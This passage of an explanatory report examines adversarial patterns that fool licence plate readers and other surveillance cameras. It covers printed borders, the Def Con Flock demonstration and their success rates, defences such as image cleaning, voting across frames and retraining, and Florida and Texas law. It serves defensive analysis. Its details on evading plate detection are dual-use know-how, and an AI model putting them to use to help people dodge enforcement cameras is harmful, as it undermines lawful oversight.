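A better algorithm could fix that, but no algorithm can make up for the lack of redundancy. Suppose an 8 and a B differ only in their two left corners, which are round on the 8 and square on the B. One attacker squares off the top corner of an 8 with a patch, and another rounds off the bottom corner of a B. Both end up with the same image, so no recognizer can read both correctly. The same holds for any two characters whose differences fit under two patches. Training on masked characters, as Shrestha and colleagues did, can't remove this limit.

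### What could restore the missing information

Plate syntax helps a little when a character is hidden. If the format requires a digit there, ten candidates remain instead of 36. A check character computed from the others, like the last digit of a payment card number, could identify one hidden character exactly, but not two. An authority would have to issue new plates to add a check character.

The vehicle register can be used to rule out numbers that no car has. Let d be the share of possible numbers in use, and suppose the used numbers are scattered at random. If one digit is hidden, the probability that the true number is the only registered candidate is (1 − d)⁹, because the other nine candidates must all be unused.

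| Share of numbers in use | One hidden digit: only one candidate left | One hidden letter or digit: only one candidate left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 91% | 70% |
| 10% | 39% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.2% | Practically never |

The register is therefore useful only where most numbers are unused. If an authority issues numbers in sequence, the neighbours of a used number are mostly in use too, and the true odds are worse than those in the table. Reading several frames doesn't add information if the mark hides the same character in all of them.

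The car's make and colour add information from outside the plate. Suppose all ten candidates are registered, and 2% of cars share the observed make and colour. The chance that none of the nine other cars matches is 0.98⁹, or about 83%. That assumes the position of the hidden character is known. If any one of seven digits might be wrong, 63 other numbers are possible, and the chance falls to about 28%. Both figures would be lower for a common model in a common colour.

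An operator could use these checks to flag a suspicious reading or to choose the most likely number. Flagging is safer, because an automatic choice could send a bill to the wrong driver. It also needs less information, since the system only has to detect that the reading doesn't match the car. But it would raise false alarms for repainted cars and for foreign cars missing from the register.

The check on make and colour would rely on another neural network, which an attacker could also try to fool. That network should be easier to certify by masking than a plate recognizer, because a car has many visible parts and a patch small enough to fit on the plate would leave most of the car unchanged. But the check fails if the attacker aims for the number of another car of the same make and colour.

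## Printed patterns and marks on real roads

Most tests of the defences described so far added faint noise to image files, which a driver can't do. A driver can only change what the camera photographs, from a distance and in varying light. This makes attacks harder, because blur and glare destroy fine detail. It also makes many of the test results less relevant, because they allowed changes of at most eight grey levels per pixel, and a mark that is still visible in the photograph usually changes pixels by far more. Robust accuracy against digital noise is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on accuracy against printed patterns.

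### A printed border around one plate

Kalidasu and Ganapathy tested a printed border outdoors against fast-alpr, using one car and one plate. They say nobody had previously tried an attack on a plate reader in difficult light. They assumed an attacker who has the reader's weights and source code but cannot access the camera or its software when driving past, and who leaves the whole plate uncovered. They spent less than $100 on the attack and had commercial coding assistants write all the code, because they wanted to know whether someone with little technical knowledge could do it.

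The researchers made one pattern to disrupt recognition and another to make the plate read as a number that differed from the true one in two characters. They photographed the car from up to 50 feet (15 metres) away in full sun, at dusk, at night under dim street lights, and at night with a flash. They took more pictures from above with a drone. For comparison, they inserted the patterns digitally into photographs of the unaltered car.

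| Pattern | Images | Fall in correct readings | Successful impersonation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disruption | All outdoor photographs | 49.2% | Not attempted |
| Disruption | Full sun only | 60.0% | Not attempted |
| Disruption | Digitally inserted | 72.5% | Not attempted |
| Impersonation | All outdoor photographs | 39.8% | 13.8% |
| Impersonation | Digitally inserted | 56.7% | 15.9% |

Each fall is a percentage of the number of correct readings without the pattern. If fast-alpr read 80 of 100 photographs correctly without the pattern, a fall of 49.2% would leave about 41 correct readings. The digital test showed more disruption than the printed pattern caused, even in full sun.

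Under flash at night, the disruption pattern increased correct readings by 35% and reduced failed detections by 44.3%. Plates reflect light back towards its source, so the flash made the plate much brighter than its surroundings and easy to read once the detector had found it. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the pattern helped the detector find the plate, because they had designed the pattern to attract the detector's box.

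All the photographs show the same plate on the same car, and they are single stills from a phone and a drone, not images from a roadside camera. The pattern also lowered the confidence of a larger version of the same detector, by 14.2% on average, compared with 20.5% for the smaller one. Kalidasu and Ganapathy don't claim that it would work on other plates, vehicles or readers. They chose not to test it on commercial readers, to avoid enabling real harm.

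### Two suggested defences that still need a test

Kalidasu and Ganapathy write that compressing and then resharpening an image can eliminate perturbations, and that clipping feature norms "would likely be sufficient" against simple attacks like theirs. They base this on earlier research and didn't test either defence on their own pattern.

A pattern that fools a plate reader from several metres away still works after the lens has blurred it, so mild compression is unlikely to remove it. Resharpening would restore the pattern's edges along with those of the characters. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary plates might do better, since it would not have learned to reproduce anything like the pattern, but an attacker with its weights could compute a new pattern against it.

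Feature norms are measured inside the network. At each place in the image, a layer outputs a list of numbers v, called features, and their norm ‖v‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Printed patches often produce unusually large norms that drown out the rest of the image. Clipping sets a ceiling c and replaces v with

v · min(1, c/‖v‖).

A ceiling of 5 shrinks features with a norm of 8 to 5 and leaves features with a norm of 4 unchanged. The defence therefore works only if the pattern produces larger norms than real plates do. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think their pattern imitates features that the network uses to read real characters, so its norms may be no larger. An attacker who knows the ceiling can also search for a pattern whose feature norms stay below it.

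A test would start with photographs of the car without a pattern, read with and without the defence, to show how much the defence reduces accuracy on clean images. The researchers would then photograph the existing pattern (the fixed test) and a new pattern computed against the defended reader (the adaptive test). Both patterns should have the same size limit, and the camera positions and lighting should match. The researchers should report missed plates and misread plates separately, because a defence may fix one problem but not the other.

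The test would also need many vehicles, since 300 photographs of one plate are weak evidence of how well the defence works on other plates. Even if the defence worked on all of 20 randomly chosen vehicles, the share of vehicles it protects could be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence.

### When the detector misses the plate

Cleaning the crop can't help if the detector has found no plate to crop. The chance of a correct reading is

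P(correct) = P(plate found) · P(correct reading | plate found).

If a pattern lowers the chance of finding the plate from 95% to 50%, even a perfect cleaning step and a perfect recognizer would read at most half the plates correctly. The same limit applies to adversarial training of the recognizer and to alarms that compare two readings of the crop.

An operator could instead clean the whole camera image before detection. A 1920 by 1080 image has 324 times as many pixels as HyperLPR's crop, so a slow method such as diffusion purification becomes even less practical. A median filter would be fast enough, but it would erase the thinnest strokes on distant plates.

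If the detector finds the plate but draws the box too wide, a simpler remedy is to locate the plate's four corners and blank out everything beyond them, so that a pattern around the plate never reaches the recognizer. This would not help with marks on the plate itself or with plates the detector misses, and an attacker could try to mislead the step that finds the corners. No test of this remedy against a printed border appears to have been published.

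### Commercial systems and repeated looks

The best evidence on how well laboratory attacks work against commercial products comes from traffic signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on the sign recognition systems built into commercial cars. Some of these attacks hide a real sign from the system and others make it report a false one. Two of the 30 attack set-ups succeeded, a rate of 6.67%, compared with 51.6% reported earlier.

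A likely reason is that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. An attack that hides the sign must then work throughout the car's approach, because a single detection defeats it. The result is weaker evidence about an attacker who has the system's weights, since published attacks on commercial products are normally made without them.

Plate readers can also benefit from taking several photographs. TheBlaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026) summarizes WIRED and 404 Media's analysis of a plate camera made by the American company Flock Safety. The camera reportedly takes about 28 to 100 photographs when something moves into view, using different exposures for the plate and the wider scene. The table shows the chance that an attack succeeds in every image if the images are independent.

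| Chance of success in one image | 5 images | 10 images | 28 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 75% |

Images of the same car are far from independent, because they all show the same pattern and the angle and light change only a little. If they were fully dependent, extra images wouldn't help, so the true chance lies between the first column and the others. Varying the exposure should make the images less alike, which is a reason to read more than one.

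The system also has to choose between conflicting readings of the same plate. If four of ten images give the true number and the other six give six different wrong ones, choosing the most common reading recovers the true number. This method fails if all six wrong readings are the same. That could happen with an attack like the light spots used by Zha and colleagues, which caused misreadings in most of the usable video frames.

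Voting across photographs would probably have stopped the printed impersonation pattern. The pattern made fast-alpr read the false number in 13.8% of the photographs and reduced correct readings by 39.8%. The true number was therefore still more common than the false one if fast-alpr had read at least 23% of the photographs correctly without the pattern. However, these figures are averages over many positions, and a fixed camera sees a car from only a few of them.

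### Infrared light and human checks

Many plate cameras use an infrared flash to photograph plates at night without dazzling drivers. Colours that look different to the eye can look alike in infrared, so a pattern computed from ordinary photographs may fade or change. The flash also makes the reflective plate stand out, much as the phone's flash did in the night test. Both effects should help the plate reader, but Kalidasu and Ganapathy leave infrared cameras to future work. They also think an attacker could overcome the pattern's failure under flash, so an operator shouldn't count on infrared light as a defence until someone has tested it against a pattern designed for infrared.

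A camera that takes both an ordinary and an infrared image could compare the two readings and flag a disagreement. Like Shen's median-filter alarm, this check would need to be tested for false alarms and against attacks aimed at both images.

Human confirmation is the most dependable protection against impersonation, because a person can still read the plate. It is practical if people check only the readings that would lead to a stop or a fine. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* gives reasons to check these readings even when nobody is attacking. It reports that police detained a motoring journalist after a camera wrongly flagged his car as stolen, and that 32% of the stolen-car alerts in a Los Angeles police audit were false. It also says that Flock cameras in Roseville, California, reportedly read only 29% of plates correctly. These figures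 are second-hand, and the Roseville one is so far below published accuracies that it may measure something else.

If disruption prevents a plate reading, people have nothing to confirm, so human checks do little unless the operator also reviews vehicles without a reading. The Flock camera reportedly detects vehicles separately from plates, so its software could list vehicles without a detected plate. Dirty plates, towed trailers and bad angles would put many ordinary vehicles on that list. The camera's logs covered more than 50,000 vehicles in about three weeks, so the operator could probably inspect only a sample.

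Commercial systems can also identify a car without its plate, as Schneier (2026) discusses in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, lists make, model, colour, body type and visible damage among the details that Flock records. These details can help an operator find a car after a misreading, but recording them raises the privacy concerns that motivate some of the attacks.

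### Public demonstrations in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the musician and engineer Benn Jordan demonstrated a decal meant to confuse plate cameras while leaving the plate readable to people. According to Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras*, the cameras' software often failed to recognize the plate as a plate and did not record it. The article gives no success rate and cites no independent test. TheBlaze reports that Max Harari's project places a pattern, meant to suppress detection, on a frame around the plate.

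The most widely reported demonstration comes from noRecognition, a project by the security specialist Bill Swearingen that makes patterns for clothing and vehicles meant to stop software from detecting people or cars. In June 2026, *No Recognition* (Startland News) described tests on ten surveillance models and listed validation against physical cameras as a goal. On 7 August, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen presented a test in which a Toyota Yaris covered in one of his patterns passed a Flock camera. Bitdefender, a security company, reports that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen said the wheels had been a challenge.

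This was one test on one camera, and Centrum.cz notes that the project published no independent audit, raw logs or complete video. A single missing record is hard to interpret, because plate cameras also fail for ordinary reasons. The logs of a different camera, a Flock model described by TheBlaze, contained about 27,000 errors caused by full storage, as well as crashes and reboots. A demonstration therefore needs passes with and without the pattern. If a camera normally misses 5% of cars, one miss could easily be chance. Five misses with the pattern, alternating with five detections of the same car without it, would be convincing.

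The project's published scores come from digital tests. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* explains that the software simulated printing and filming and had full access to the models' weights. On a detector taken from an installed camera, the patterns prevented detection in 148 of 240 cases, or 61.7%. On YOLOv5, a widely used open-source detector, the figure was 90%.

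Swearingen has no single pattern that works on all eleven models in the project, although some reports say that he defeated all of them, so a driver who doesn't know which model a camera uses can't rely on one pattern. The results on these open-source models also don't establish that the patterns can fool Flock cameras, police body cameras or devices running Clearview AI, a face recognition service, although Jalopnik infers that they can. A vendor may have retrained or replaced the open-source model, and attacks often failed on commercial systems in the 2024 traffic sign tests.

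No maker of plate readers appears to have published a test of how printed patterns affect its reader. Flock responded to the analysis of its camera by saying that removing or tampering with cameras is illegal and that researchers can report vulnerabilities through its disclosure policy, but it did not address printed patterns.

The hackers copied the stolen camera's software, which reportedly finds people, vehicles and plates on the camera itself, while Flock's servers read the plate numbers. Someone with a stolen camera of this design could therefore study its detector in full but would still lack the recognizer, which is another reason to defend the detector first.

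### Retraining on patterns that have been seen

Swearingen doesn't publish his strongest patterns because camera operators could use them to retrain their models. A network trained on images of a particular pattern will probably learn to ignore it. But the owner of a pattern generator can run a new search against the retrained network, as Shrestha and colleagues did with some success on Nepalese characters. Swearingen's project already sells some garments with a unique pattern.

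Secrecy also hurts the project, because nobody else can check its claims. An independent laboratory could test the patterns under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the success rates.

Keeping a pattern off the internet protects it only until someone drives it past a camera, which records an image the operator can train on. But the operator has to notice the image, and the detection software won't flag it. A vendor that relies on retraining therefore needs to sample recordings in which something moved but the software found no vehicle. Many of these will show animals, shadows or rain.

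How much retraining helps depends on how quickly the operator and the attacker work. Suppose the operator updates the recognizer every U days, each update makes existing patterns useless, and the attacker needs A days to produce a new one. The attacker then has a working pattern for a share 1 − A/U of the time, or never if A is at least U. If A is 7, the attacker has a working pattern 92% of the time with updates every 90 days, and 50% of the time with updates every 14 days.

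Each of these assumptions could fail. Many updates will leave old patterns partly effective, because the new network is trained on mostly the same data. But the attacker may not get the new weights. If the attacker has to steal another camera after every update to get them, frequent retraining is a substantial obstacle even though no single version of the network is robust.

Srugim's *השיטה שהופכת אנשים ל"בלתי נראים" למצלמות מעקב*, an Israeli news report, predicts that vendors will retrain their models but says that updating millions of installed cameras is complex and expensive. That is probably true of cameras that someone has to update in person. Updates are easier in a system like Flock's, where the cameras receive software over the mobile network and a new recognizer on the servers would serve all of them at once. Checking that the new model still reads ordinary plates well may take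 longer than distributing it.

Ordinary updates can also make old patterns obsolete without anyone training against them. The artist Adam Harvey designed make-up and hairstyles in 2010 to defeat face detection, and he now warns that they no longer work, according to Assodigitale.

A vendor can get more out of a captured pattern by using it as a starting point for adversarial training. The vendor could adapt Wu and colleagues' method to search the area around the plate instead of a rectangle. The detector needs this training as much as the recognizer does.

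### The law on altered plates

Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (2025) makes it a second-degree misdemeanour to knowingly attach material "onto or around any license plate" if it interferes with the plate's legibility or detectability, or with the ability to record it. A printed border that leaves every character visible could therefore be illegal in Florida. Before the act took effect on 1 October 2025, attaching such material was a noncriminal traffic infraction.

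The act also created an offence for a "license plate obscuring device". Florida Senate's *License plate obscuring device prohibited; penalties* (2025) defines this as a manual, electronic or mechanical device designed or adapted to be installed on a vehicle for purposes that include hiding a plate or interfering with its detection or recording. Buying or possessing one is a second-degree misdemeanour, making or selling one is a first-degree misdemeanour, and using one to help commit a crime or escape arrest is a third-degree felony. Carscoops argues that the definition is broad enough to cover Jordan's decal, but a court would have to decide whether a printed sheet counts as a device.

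Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their border is legal in Texas. They read the state's Transportation Code as prohibiting coatings, coverings and stickers that interfere with a plate, but not a border that lies entirely outside it. They cite a federal case in which the court held that a licence plate frame is not an "insignia" under that law, and two others in which a frame could be illegal because it covered part of the text. A court might take a different view of a border designed to defeat a plate reader.

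Florida's device offence could also affect people who test defences, because it covers possession and has no exception for research. A university or vendor there would need legal advice before making printed patterns, even for a test on private land.
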